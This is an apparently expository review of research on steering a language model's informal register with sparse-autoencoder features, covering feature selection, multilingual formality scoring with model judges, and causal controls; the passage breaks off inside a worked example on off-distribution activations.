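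With the same similarity, adding v with α = 100 has the same effect on the stream as raising the activation of each of the ten features by about 22. The score Δ doesn't measure whether the features ever reach such values together on real text.

The layer-9 vector changed the formality of English, Hebrew and Russian output somewhat more than the layer-20 vector did, even though the layer-9 cluster was looser.

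### The AxBench comparison

A feature can be excellent at detecting slang and still have little effect when a researcher amplifies it, so choosing features by when they are active may not find ones that work for steering. A feature's activation depends on its encoder weights, which read the residual stream, while steering adds its decoder vector.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested methods for detection and steering on the same concepts. They took 500 concepts per layer from a public list of feature descriptions, which a language model wrote from the texts that activate each feature. For each concept, they generated 72 examples that contained it and 72 that didn't. They then used each method to steer answers to unrelated instructions towards the concept. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The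 overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 gives an overall score of 0.

The table gives results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, the model and layer that Kialy and colleagues later used. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.940 | 1.075 |
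| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.966 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.955 | 0.322 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.933 | 0.108 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.631 | 0.191 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.924 | 0.186 |

Using labelled examples to choose the feature, as one does with Δ, greatly improved detection but did not change steering performance. The probe detected concepts almost as well as the difference of means but steered only a third as well. These results are evidence against treating a high Δ as a sign that a feature will steer the output.

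How far these results apply to informal register is less certain. A typical test concept was a subject to mention, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas register affects how a whole answer sounds. Wu and colleagues also steered with one feature at a time, not an average of ten. They attribute part of the poor result to the automatic feature descriptions, which tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract concepts. If a description is wrong, the feature gets a lower score because it is tested on a concept it doesn't represent.

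### Selecting features by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that poor steering results came from the choice of features. They distinguish input features, which activate on particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. In the 2B version of Gemma 2, a layer-8 feature activated strongly on the word "primary". Turning it up slightly had no relevant effect on how the model continued "She saw a", and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, turning up a layer-22 feature for hair made the model describe a girl in the crowd with "her hair a mess".

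To find output features, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a decoder vector favours, using the same kind of vocabulary projection as above. They then run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with and without the feature turned up strongly, and look at the token from the list that the model ranks highest. The output score is the resulting rise in P, where

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

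Here p is the token's probability, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A feature that makes one of its own tokens nearly certain scores close to 1. The test needs only one or two runs of the model and no examples of the concept.

On the same benchmark, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, steering with unfiltered features scored 0.293. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised this to 0.546, compared with 0.322 for the difference of means. The filtered score is about 1.9 times the unfiltered one. The almost threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the 0.191 of Wu and colleagues. The filter also removes concepts along with features, so the higher average covers only concepts for which the autoencoder had a good output feature, while the scores for the other methods cover all of them. Someone who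 wants to steer register needs a good output feature for that particular concept, and the autoencoder may not have one.

Kialy and colleagues changed the formality of the output with vectors from layers 9 and 20, although results from Arad and colleagues suggest that neither layer is a promising place to look for features that steer. Arad and colleagues found mainly input features in the first half of the model and output features in the last third. Layer 9 is in the first quarter, and layer 20 is close to the middle, where both scores tend to be low. One possible explanation is that the output score depends on a jump in the probability of one listed word, while register shows up as small changes in many words and in sentence structure. A feature with an informal effect could then have a low output score. Averaging ten features may also help, but Arad and colleagues tested single features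 and left combinations as an open question.

### Results from 2026

A later study by Jørgensen and Hansen, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), supports selecting features by activity. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that Stack Exchange users had given their own posts. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, then matched features to tags by how well this share predicted the tag. They kept the 50 best matches in each forum. Steering Gemma-2-9B-IT with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common lightweight form of fine-tuning, in several forums, but not as well as prompting.

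Jørgensen and Hansen's method originally included the output score as a filter, but removing it made only a modest difference. They found this surprising, since a feature can correlate with a tag without having any causal effect. Their result suggests that poor descriptions explain much of the low AxBench scores for autoencoders. However, keeping the 50 best matches selects concepts that the autoencoder represents well, as the filter of Arad and colleagues does.

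*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested several scoring rules, including the difference in activation frequency, which is the same kind of score as Δ. It steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B with sets of features instead of single ones. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Model and task | No steering | Difference of means | Features chosen by activation frequency |
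|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 58.9 |
| Gemma, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 47.6 |
| Gemma, less toxic text | 62.5 | 70.8 | 72.9 |
| Llama, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 68.9 |
| Llama, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.4 |
| Llama, less toxic text | 62.8 | 67.9 | 73.1 |

The autoencoder features did better in five of the six comparisons, whereas in AxBench they did worse. Using many features at once may explain much of this reversal. Sentiment is also closer to register than most of the benchmark's concepts are, since it affects a whole text.

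Liu and colleagues found that the top-ranked features weren't the best set. Success rose at first as they added features from further down the list, then levelled off or fell. They also built 32 sets, each combining the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150, and some of these beat the original top 100. Better sets therefore probably exist, but a few wins in 32 attempts don't show that random choice is generally better.

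They attribute the gap to feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one concept among several similar features, some of which rank low because they are seldom active. Adding low-ranked features whose decoder vectors resemble those of top-ranked ones helped a little. For example, the result for sentiment in Gemma rose from 47.6% to 48.4%. Splitting could matter more in the work of Kialy and colleagues. If the autoencoder has separate features for Hebrew and Russian informality, each will rank highly in only one language, and the intersection will discard both.

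The most general objection is a proof in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) that records of a model's activations and outputs on ordinary text do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Such records show how the output varies with the combinations of activations that occur in the text, but steering usually moves the residual stream in a direction that these combinations don't cover. Two models could have identical records and respond in opposite ways to the same intervention, so no score calculated from the records alone, including Δ, can establish what effect steering will have.

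In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that an activity-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

The remedy is to calculate the effect from the model itself. If F is a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of a word, a small push along a feature's decoder vector d changes F by approximately

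change in F ≈ α · average of (d · ∇F)

The gradient ∇F measures how sensitive F is to each number in the residual stream, and one backward pass per prompt is enough to compute it for all features. Guo and colleagues switched off single features in four combinations of model and autoencoder. In cases where switching off the feature had any effect, a gradient prediction gave the right direction of change 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe was at a disadvantage because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change for features that were active only earlier in the prompt. The gradient approximation is most accurate for small pushes, and the pushes in Gemma's register steering were large.

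The proof concerns what could happen, but in the Stack Exchange results, features chosen by activity often do steer as expected. For informal register, F could be the log-probability of a casual continuation minus that of a formal one with the same content. Ranking features by their effect on F would show whether the ten that Kialy and colleagues chose are among the most effective or merely among the most active on slang. The steering experiments measured the effect of the finished vector directly, so the choice of features doesn't undermine them, but another vector might have worked better. The simplest candidate is the difference of means between the slang and literal activations, which the researchers had already recorded but did not test as a steering vector.

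## Scoring formality in different languages

To test whether a vector steers register, researchers need a formality score that is roughly comparable across languages. This is difficult because English speakers show formality mostly through word choice, while Japanese speakers have to choose a polite or plain verb ending in almost every sentence.

### What formality consists of

| Language | Less formal | More formal | Meaning |
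|---|---|---|---|
| English | Can't make it, sorry. | I am afraid that I cannot attend. | |
| German | Kannst du mir helfen? | Können Sie mir helfen? | Can you help me? |
| Hindi | Vaha chikitsak hai. | Ve chikitsak hain. | She is a doctor. |
| Japanese | Ashita iku. | Ashita ikimasu. | I'm going tomorrow. |
| Korean | Gyejwa gaeseolhae jwo. | Gyejwa gaeseolhae jusipsio. | Create an account. |

The casual English sentence has a contraction, leaves out its subject and uses the everyday phrase "make it" where the formal one has "attend". English grammar requires none of these choices, and a sentence like "The museum opens at nine" would suit either a text message or a guidebook.

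German speakers can vary their wording in the same way, but they must also choose a pronoun when they address someone, which is called the T/V distinction. They use *du* for friends and family and *Sie* for strangers and business contacts, and the verb changes with the pronoun. A sentence that addresses nobody, such as "Das Museum öffnet um neun" ("The museum opens at nine"), doesn't require this choice.

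In Hindi and Bengali, the choice also arises when someone talks about a third person. In Bengali, "has done" is *korechhe*, or *korechhen* if the speaker is showing respect for the person who did it. The Hindi example in the table comes from *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, where Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out that the speaker has to choose either the honorific or the non-honorific version. Hindi also has three grades of "you", which are *tū*, *tum* and *āp*, from intimate to respectful.

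Japanese and Korean speakers must choose a level of formality in nearly every full sentence, because the ending of the main verb marks it. In Japanese, even "The museum opens at nine" ends in either plain *aku* or polite *akimasu*. Japanese also has separate honorific verbs, such as *irassharu* for "go" when a respected person is going.

Korean has six speech styles, two of which are falling out of use, according to *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2022). In the other four, the request in the table ends in *jwo* (the hae style), *jwoyo* (haeyo), *jwora* (haera) or *jusipsio* (hapsyo). Yoon and colleagues class hae and haeyo as informal, and haera and hapsyo as formal. But haeyo is polite, and speakers use haera towards someone of lower standing, so neither has an obvious place on a single scale from casual to formal.

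These differences affect what a steering test measures. None of the 20 English sentence openings that Kialy and colleagues translated for their test contains the word "you". The German completions therefore seldom needed *du* or *Sie*, so their scores must depend mostly on vocabulary and syntax. A Japanese completion that finishes the sentence, however, must end in a plain or polite form. In Hindi, openings such as "She believes the new restaurant downtown" contain a pronoun, so the translator made part of the choice of formality before any steering.

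Honorifics also depend on who the sentence is about, so they don't directly measure a text's formality. Mukherjee and colleagues examined about 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each of Hindi and Bengali, mostly about individual people, and found honorific forms in 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones. Writers tended to omit honorifics for infamous people, children and foreigners. A scorer that equated honorifics with formality would class an encyclopedia entry as casual if it omitted them because its subject was infamous.

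### Trained classifiers

One way to score formality is to train a model on texts that people have rated or rewritten. Briakou, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Olá, Bonjour, Salve! XFORMAL*, extended the Yahoo Answers approach to Brazilian Portuguese, French and Italian. Crowdworkers wrote four formal versions of each of 1,000 informal sentences per language. In samples of 200 rewrites per language, the workers had rephrased something in 58% to 75% of cases, changed punctuation in 64% to 76% and corrected capitalization in 43% to 60%. As in English, much of the formality in these data comes from cleaner punctuation and capitalization.

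Briakou and colleagues started with about 4,000 English sentences that people had rated for formality on a seven-point scale. They machine-translated the sentences, kept the original ratings, and trained a multilingual model to predict them so that it could score new sentences. To check the model, five crowdworkers then rated 200 sentences in each language. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the crowdworkers' ratings was 0.81 in English, 0.71 in French, 0.70 in Italian and 0.64 in Brazilian Portuguese.

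This method assumes that translation preserves formality, which is least likely when the two languages' grammars mark formality differently. English "you" doesn't mark formality, so a translation program has to choose between the informal *tu* and the formal *vous* in French. If it uses *vous* in a sentence that English speakers rated as casual, the training data will pair *vous* with a casual rating. This may be one reason for the lower correlations outside English, though the paper doesn't test this.

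A rewrite can also be formal in one respect and not in another. One of the Italian sentences, "in bocca al lupo!" ("good luck!"), has the formal version "Ti rivolgo un sincero augurio!" ("I send you a sincere wish!"). The vocabulary is much more formal, but *ti* is the familiar "you". A model trained on such rewrites would probably score the sentence as formal, but a check for polite pronouns would class it as informal.

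### Checks for grammatical forms

CoCoA-MT, a dataset that Nădejde and colleagues released in 2022, supports checks of this kind. It contains English sentences with a formal and an informal translation, and annotators marked the words that carry the difference, such as *Sie* and *du*. A program can then look for the marked words in a new translation. The usual score is

accuracy = outputs with the requested form / outputs with either form

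The accuracy calculation excludes outputs that contain neither a formal nor an informal marker, as *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) explains. Suppose a model is asked for formal translations of 100 sentences, and 40 translations contain a formal marker, 10 an informal one and 50 neither. The accuracy is 40/50, or 80%, although the program found formal markers in only 40% of all the translations. Reports of the score should therefore include the share of outputs it covers, especially for a language like German, where many sentences contain no marker.

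*Sockeye 3* (2022), which describes a translation toolkit, used CoCoA-MT to test formality control in German, Spanish, Hindi and Japanese. So annotated forms exist for three of the six held-out languages that Kialy and colleagues chose. But the annotations are for translations of particular sentences, and would need adapting for free completions.

Where no annotations exist, researchers can write rules to identify formality. *Interactive-Chain-Prompting* (2023) used rules to pick formal and informal sentences from film subtitles. A Spanish sentence counted as formal if it contained the pronoun *usted* and the possessive *su*, and as informal if it had a familiar pronoun, a familiar possessive and suitable verb endings. These strict rules select clear examples but would miss many others. "¿Tienes hambre?" ("Are you hungry?") is clearly informal, but it contains no pronoun because Spanish speakers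 usually drop the subject. For French, one rule treats a verb ending in *-ez* as formal, but French speakers also use that ending when they address several friends.

Korean verb endings are more regular, and checking them can correct a language model's mistakes. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoCar*, evaluated Korean in-car assistants, which have to keep to one speech style. Language models used as judges often confused two neighbouring polite styles, haeyo and hapsyo. The researchers added a program that checks the ending of every sentence and rejects an answer if any ending belongs to the wrong style. This raised agreement with human annotators from 0.69 to 0.94, with most of the gain coming from those two styles. For hapsyo alone, GPT-5-mini's agreement rose by 52 percentage points. A similar check would be useful in Japanese, where verb endings also show politeness.

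Newer datasets are larger but don't cover most of the held-out languages. *FAME-MT Dataset* (2024) provides 11.2 million translations in 112 European language pairs, compared with six pairs in CoCoA-MT. A program assigned the formal and informal labels, so the labels include its errors. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish that human annotators revised and checked, but its labels describe kinds of politeness and rudeness rather than formality.

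### Two prompts for a language model as judge

Steering studies that cover many languages use a language model to score formality because it can score text in any language it reads, without training data or a list of forms. Kialy and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 20 texts at a time and asked it to score each one from 0 to 1. Their prompt defines 0 as very informal, with slang and colloquial language as examples, and 1 as very formal, professional and academic. It doesn't mention pronouns or honorifics.

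Gurgurov and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to score the formality of text as 0 (casual), 1 (neutral or mixed) or 2 (formal and polite). They told the model to consider T/V distinctions, such as German *du* and *Sie*, and the honorific systems of Japanese and Korean, and to ignore the text's topic, correctness and language.

The two prompts could lead to different scores for the same sentence. "Schauen Sie mal, echt cool hier!" ("Have a look, it's really cool here!") combines the polite pronoun *Sie* with casual words. It would score near the casual end under the first prompt, which emphasizes word choice, but *Sie* could raise its score under the second. "Die Prüfungsergebnisse waren zufriedenstellend" ("The exam results were satisfactory") would score high under the first prompt, but it addresses nobody, so it is unclear whether it can count as polite under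 the second.

The second prompt is better suited to languages with grammatical formality, although it merges formality with politeness. The first prompt avoids this, but its scale fits English best. Kialy and colleagues warn that their judge may apply Western ideas of formality to languages such as Amharic and Thai. In relaxed conversation, for example, Thai speakers often end sentences with the polite particle *khrap* or *kha*, and a scale from slang to academic prose gives the judge no guidance on how to score that.

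A model can judge formality less reliably in one language than in another, even when the grammar gives a clear answer. When Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4o label honorific use in the Wikipedia articles in their study, it agreed with native speakers on 93% of a Hindi sample and 85% of a Bengali one. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.78 for Hindi and 0.47 for Bengali. This correction is needed because most of the articles use honorifics, so a judge that always answered "honorific" would also agree with people most of the time. The native speakers agreed with each other more closely, with kappas of 0.97 for Hindi and 0.89 for Bengali.

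### How well the judges agree with people

Gurgurov and colleagues checked their judge, Qwen3-8B, only against two larger Qwen3 models, with 30 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models re-scored 47,580 items for each of two steered models and agreed with Qwen3-8B on 91% to 93% of them. These figures cover all the properties in the study, not formality alone. The larger models may also share Qwen3-8B's errors, so their agreement does not show that its scores are correct.

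To compare their judge with people, Kialy and colleagues had one fluent speaker in each of four languages, either an author or an acquaintance, rate 30 completions. The table gives the correlations between these ratings and the judge's scores. They don't report the 95% intervals, which were calculated from the sample size with the standard formula.

| Language | Judge and human | 95% interval | Two humans |
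|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.803 | 0.62 to 0.90 | not reported |
| English | 0.768 | 0.56 to 0.88 | 0.814 |
| Hebrew | 0.474 | 0.14 to 0.71 | 0.615 |
| Russian | 0.368 | 0.01 to 0.64 | not reported |

The judge scores formality well in German and English, but its agreement in Russian could be close to zero. German is the only held-out language in the table. Nobody checked the scores for Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian or Amharic, so the evidence for those languages depends on a judge of unknown accuracy.

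Kialy and colleagues defend the judge partly by pointing out that people also disagree about formality. They cite published correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7 between human raters and conclude that the judge falls within this range. It does for German and English, but its correlations for Hebrew and Russian are below 0.5. With only 30 texts per language, chance could explain both the shortfall and part of the agreement.

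They also found that the judge's average score was within 0.10 of the human average in every language, and infer that its errors are random noise. Random noise would be fairly harmless, since it would make the measured effect of the steering coefficient on formality smaller than the true one. But similar averages don't establish that the errors are random. If the judge scored formally steered texts 0.2 too high and informally steered ones 0.2 too low, the averages could match while the difference between the two conditions was overstated by 0.4. Comparing the human and judge scores separately at each coefficient would test whether the errors depend on steering.

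Finally, they re-scored the same 120 texts with two reworded prompts. The original scores correlated at about 0.77 with each new set, and the scores for 89% of the texts varied by less than 0.20 across the prompts, so the results don't depend heavily on the exact wording. This is evidence of consistency more than of accuracy, because a model that misjudges Russian slang will probably misjudge it under all three prompts.

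The case for relying on the judge is strong enough to justify trusting a large formality shift in German or English, but not fine comparisons between languages. If the shift is smaller in Georgian than in Japanese, the difference could just as easily come from the judge's scoring as from the vector's effect.

### Broken text and casual English

Scoring errors could create a false steering effect only if they grow with the coefficient. Strong steering can break a text, leaving repeated words, fragments and missing punctuation, which a judge may mistake for casual writing. The scale that Kialy and colleagues used has no separate score for broken text, but they also tested random vectors of the same length, and these did not lower the formality scores. They monitored perplexity too, but this can miss repetition, because a model easily predicts a phrase once it has started to repeat.

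Gurgurov and colleagues dealt with the problem by having the judge rate relevance separately, giving a 0 to answers that are empty, repetitive or off-topic. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so an answer with a 0 for relevance gets a 0 overall, however casual it looks.

A reply in the wrong language can distort the score in another way. Suppose ten Thai completions each score 0.5 without steering. Under informal steering, eight are unchanged and two switch to casual English, which the judge scores at 0.1. The average falls to 0.42, although the Thai is no more casual. Kialy and colleagues calculated their correlations from all completions, including those that had switched language, and switching was more common under informal steering.

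Gurgurov and colleagues also told the judge to ignore language when rating relevance, so that rating doesn't reveal the problem. When they steered register alone, a relevant reply in casual English to a Japanese question could receive full marks. When they steered register and language together, they added a score from a language-identification program. Researchers could remove the problem from any register experiment by running the same program on every completion and calculating formality only from those in the language of the prompt.

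## Evidence that the features cause the change in register

A feature that is active on slang may help the model write casually, or it may only respond to slang already in the text. Saying that a feature "controls" informal register could mean several things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim about the features | Test | Tested for informal register? |
|---|---|---|
| They are active on informal text | Compare their activity on informal and other text | Yes, on slang and literal uses of the same words |
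| Adding them makes the output informal (sufficiency) | Add their decoder vectors during generation and compare with other vectors of the same length | Yes |
| Removing them stops informal output (necessity) | Set their activations to zero while the model writes casually | No |
| The model normally uses them to set its register | Change them only within the range they have on ordinary text, and trace which later computations respond | No |

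A probe can detect a feature in a model's activations even when changing those activations doesn't change the output. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) describes an extreme case from in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. A probe identified the task from the activations with 100% accuracy, but changing the activations at any single position never transferred the task to another run. Transfer required changing nearly all the positions together.

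Showing that a set of features is sufficient to make a model's output casual doesn't show that the features are necessary, because the model may have other ways of producing casual language. It also doesn't show that the model ordinarily works this way, because strong steering could trigger computations that play no part in its normal writing.

### Steering in English, Hebrew and Russian

Kialy and colleagues tested sufficiency with 20 unfinished sentences in each language. Fifteen were neutral, such as "The presentation was", and five were already casual, such as "Dude, the game last night was". Gemma completed each one at six coefficients (−150, −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100), which gave 120 completions per language. The researchers correlated GPT-4o-mini's formality scores with the coefficient, separately for the layer-20 and layer-9 vectors.

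| Language | Correlation, layer 20 | Variance explained | Correlation, layer 9 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.506 | 26% | −0.623 | 39% |
| Hebrew | −0.398 | 16% | −0.637 | 41% |
| Russian | −0.505 | 26% | −0.631 | 40% |

The correlations are negative because formality falls as α rises. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in the scores that a straight-line relationship with α accounts for. For English at layer 20, this is (−0.506)² ≈ 0.256, or about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between the openings, any randomness in the model's output, errors by the judge and any effect of α that doesn't follow a straight line.

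The published p-values, all below 0.00001, were calculated as if the 120 completions were independent, but the same 20 openings were used at every coefficient. Because the set of openings never changed, the repetition is unlikely to have created a false effect, and it may even make a real one harder to detect. "Yo, that party was" probably leads to casual text at most coefficients, which adds variation that α does not explain. Calculating a separate slope for each opening would remove that variation. The more serious limit is that 20 openings are a small sample of what people ask a model to write.

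Separate slopes would also show how many openings moved the wrong way, which could be a fair number even with a correlation of −0.5. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, derived steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between examples and was often the opposite.

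Register seems to be one of the easier properties to steer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compared many stylistic traits in a Qwen and a Llama model, and formal and informal tone were both among the ten most steerable in each model. Tweet style was among the ten least steerable in each, although tweets are usually informal. The traits that worked best tended to affect a whole text and to resemble the way language models already write.

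The results are stronger at layer 9, where the features form the looser cluster. Kialy and colleagues infer from this that how closely features resemble each other and how well they steer are different properties. That may be right, but the comparison favors layer 9. Activations in the residual stream are probably shorter there, so adding a steering vector of the same length changes their direction more. Testing whether the layer-9 features are more effective in themselves would require scaling the steering vector in proportion to the length of the activations at each layer.

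### Ten random features instead

If Gemma wrote more casually after any large change to its activations, the correlations would not be evidence that the chosen features caused the change in register. Kialy and colleagues therefore drew five random sets of ten features from the autoencoder and made a vector from each set the same way they had from the chosen features. They tested these vectors in English and German at −150, 0 and 150, with 20 completions for each condition.

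| Language and vector | Formality at α = −150 | Formality at α = 150 | Correlation with α |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, chosen features | 0.615 | 0.165 | −0.791 |
| English, random features | 0.434 | 0.435 | 0.006 |
| German, chosen features | 0.660 | 0.205 | −0.743 |
| German, random features | 0.470 | 0.439 | −0.060 |

Without steering, the averages were 0.419 in English and 0.488 in German. The chosen vector moved the English average by about 0.20 towards formal and 0.25 towards informal, while the random vectors barely changed it. The correlations for the five random sets in English had a standard deviation of 0.133, which is about what chance produces with 60 completions per set.

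This is good evidence that the direction of the steering matters, at least in English and German. There was no such control in Hebrew or Russian.

The English correlation of −0.791 is not comparable with the −0.506 of the main experiment, because the control used more widely spaced coefficients. Wider spacing strengthens a correlation by making α vary more relative to the noise. With the same slope and noise as in the main experiment, the control's three coefficients would have given about −0.64. The rest of the difference may come partly from chance and partly from the coefficient of 150, which lies outside the coherent range.

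Random features are also a weak control, because most of them will have nothing to do with the sentence. A stricter control would use features that are active on the same target words as often as the chosen ones, but equally often on slang and literal uses. If those left formality unchanged too, the effect would have to come from what distinguishes slang from literal use.

### Could the text simply be damaged?

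Since a judge may mistake broken text for casual text, damage alone could lower the formality score.

Kialy and colleagues argue that damage to the text doesn't explain the scores, because text steered with random vectors at ±150 received ordinary scores. But that text was coherent, so this control can't show how the judge would score damaged text. The chosen vector does damage the output above 100, and the score of 0.165 at 150 may partly reflect this.

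Degraded text is less of a concern in the main experiment, which stopped at a coefficient of 100. Up to that point, Gemma's own perplexity stayed low in all nine languages. Because a model may give its own text low perplexity even when the text is poor, the researchers also measured perplexity with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and, for the Hebrew texts, with DictaLM 2.0, a Hebrew model. The median stayed below 25 for most languages. It was within twice the unsteered level for coefficients between −50 and 50, but they state no such limit for stronger ones. They also left out completions with a perplexity above 10,000, the most badly broken ones, and a median can hide damage to a minority of texts. Some rise in perplexity would be harmless, though, since slang is less predictable than standard prose.

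The results of formal steering also make general damage an unlikely explanation for the main result. Damage should lower the score whichever way the vector points, but a coefficient of −150 raised the English score from 0.419 to 0.615. The completions fit this too. For "In my opinion, the movie was", strong formal steering led to measured, explanatory prose in every language, and informal steering at 100 led to phrases such as "so good" in English. Damage may still exaggerate the effect at the informal end. A simple check would be to repeat phrases or delete words in formal completions and see whether the judge's scores fall.

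### Could the vector stand for enthusiasm or youth culture?

The random vectors do not rule out the possibility that a steering vector has a specific meaning other than informality. Besides slang, the top-ranked feature favours "rappers" and "streetwear", which could appear in a formal article. The second-ranked feature favours "coolest" and "awesome", which express praise. Steering with these features might therefore make the model write about youth culture, or with enthusiasm, and the casual wording would follow from that.

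The test sentences make this hard to rule out. Sixteen of the 20 English openings stop just before a judgement, as in "The coffee from that shop tastes" or "The vacation we took was". A model steered toward enthusiasm would finish them with something like "amazing!", which a judge would probably rate as less formal than "pleasant". The continuation describing a party as "LIT last night!" has the same problem, because it is both more excited and more casual than its formal counterpart.

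Praise alone is unlikely to explain the features, because common slang targets in the data include the Russian *tresh* ("trash") and the Hebrew *dafuk* ("messed up"), which people mostly use to complain. Strong evaluation, good or bad, could still explain them.

Kialy and colleagues don't claim that their features are independent of content. They call a strict separation of register from content ill-posed, because speakers create an informal register partly through what they choose to say and how warmly they say it. They suggest that the features may capture something broader than slang, such as signalling group membership. If so, taboo words, in-group jargon and switching between languages should activate some of the same features, a prediction other researchers could test.

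Casualness and enthusiasm are hard to separate in many sentences, but not in all. "Shop's shut, gotta come back tomorrow" is casual without being enthusiastic, and a formal letter of congratulation can be very enthusiastic. Openings that call for directions, a refusal or an apology would be a much better test than openings that ask for opinions. If the vector still produced contractions and missing subjects there, enthusiasm would be a poor explanation for the change in register.

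The researchers also have not tested a vector for positive sentiment, or for strong sentiment of either kind, with the same length and at the same layer as the informal vector. They could measure how much it lowers formality, and how much the informal vector changes sentiment. Both measurements are needed because such side effects can occur in only one direction. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), steering a Qwen model towards toxic language also made its summaries more negative, but steering it towards negative sentiment did not make them significantly more toxic.

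### Could it be English vocabulary?

Because the features mostly favour English words, the vector might work by making casual English words more likely. In English output this would be hard to tell apart from a change of register. In Hebrew and Russian it would show up as English words in the text or as a switch to English.

Such switches were rare. Hebrew and Russian had 120 completions each, and more than 95% stayed in their own language. The film opening produced the Russian *krutym* ("awesome") and *bomba* ("a blast"), and a Hebrew phrase meaning "really fun". Kialy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses each language's own slang rather than translating English expressions.

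The Russian example is weaker evidence than it looks. *Bomba* was the most frequent slang target in the Russian data, with 12.6% of the instances, so the vector was built partly from features that respond to that word. Its appearance in the output could be an effect on one word and not on register. To rule this out, the researchers could delete all target words from the output, or drop the completions that contain them, and score the rest again. *Krutym* is not among the five most frequent targets, but a single example is not enough to show that the vector changes register.

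English words in the text therefore can't explain the effect in Hebrew and Russian. The model might still use English as an intermediate step internally, and neither the random vectors nor the language check tests for this.

### Is it these features, or any direction nearby?

Even if the vector does shift register, it would still be unclear how much the autoencoder contributes. The obvious comparison, which has not been tested, is with the difference between the mean slang and mean literal activations, scaled to the same length as the vector.

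If the difference of means worked equally well, the ten features would be one convenient way to find a direction that simpler methods also find. If it worked much worse, that would suggest that choosing features shared by three languages had filtered out something unhelpful, such as the meanings of particular words. Without this comparison, the steering results show that the averaged vector is enough to change the register, but not that it matters that the vector came from these features. Kialy and colleagues also didn't test the ten features one at a time, so a few of them might produce most of the effect.

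### Removing the features

Steering with a negative coefficient might look like a test of necessity, but it is a different operation. To remove the features, a researcher subtracts whatever each one currently contributes to the residual stream:

h' = h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + f₁₀d₁₀)

The sum adds up each of the ten features' activation times its decoder vector, so it changes nothing at a token where none of them is active. Steering at −150 shifts the residual stream by the full 150 at every token, whether or not the features are active.

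When the prompt opened casually, as in "Yo, that party was", formal steering removed the casual tone. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that the features are necessary for the casual tone. It shows that the vector can override a casual prompt, but the tone might have come from other features that the strong steering outweighed.

A proper test would get the model to write casually, through a casual prompt or an explicit request, with the ten features switched off. The researcher would then switch off ten other features instead, equally active on the same text, to see how much of the change comes from removing features in general. If the text became more formal only when the original ten were off, those features would be necessary for at least part of the model's informal language.

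The effect may well be partial, because most of the features that distinguish slang from literal use are specific to one language, and some of these could produce casual language without the shared ten. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* reports similar redundancy for in-context learning, where adding noise to any single example never disrupted the task. A small effect would therefore mean that the ten features are not essential, though the model might still use them.

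### Pushing the model into states it never reaches

Another objection to steering in general is that it may give the later layers of a model an activation that no text would produce. Those layers were trained on activations that text produces, so their response to the steered activation might be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied three common ways of changing activations, one of which adds a difference of means. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution, even when they had the intended effect on the output. The researchers call this shift harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a computation that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under intervention.

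They show how this can happen in a network with three units. The network sums the units' outputs and assigns an input to class A if the total is above zero. One might think of A as informal and B as formal. Each class has two natural inputs, and the steering vector is the mean of the A inputs minus the mean of the B inputs.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
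| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input plus vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input plus vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

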